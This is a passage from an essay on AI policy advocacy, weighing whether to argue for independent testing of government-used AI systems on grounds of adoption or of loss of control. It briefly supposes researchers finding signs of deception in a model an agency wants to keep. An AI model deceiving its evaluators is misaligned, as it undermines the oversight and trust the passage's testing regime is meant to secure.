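The terms would meet resistance. Developers may refuse access to protect trade secrets, and the Pentagon will not publish weaknesses in systems it is using. In that case, a confidential report to every agency that uses the system would be a reasonable substitute. Mentioning loss of control could also lose the support of an official who would otherwise have agreed, though nobody has measured how often that happens. The White House's decision to adopt the research in 2025 is mildly reassuring, since some of the people asking for it had warned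 of mass deaths.

The middle course stops working when the two reasons conflict, as when researchers find signs of deception in a model that an agency wants to keep. An advocate who had mentioned only adoption would then be asking the agency to give up the only benefit the advocate had promised.
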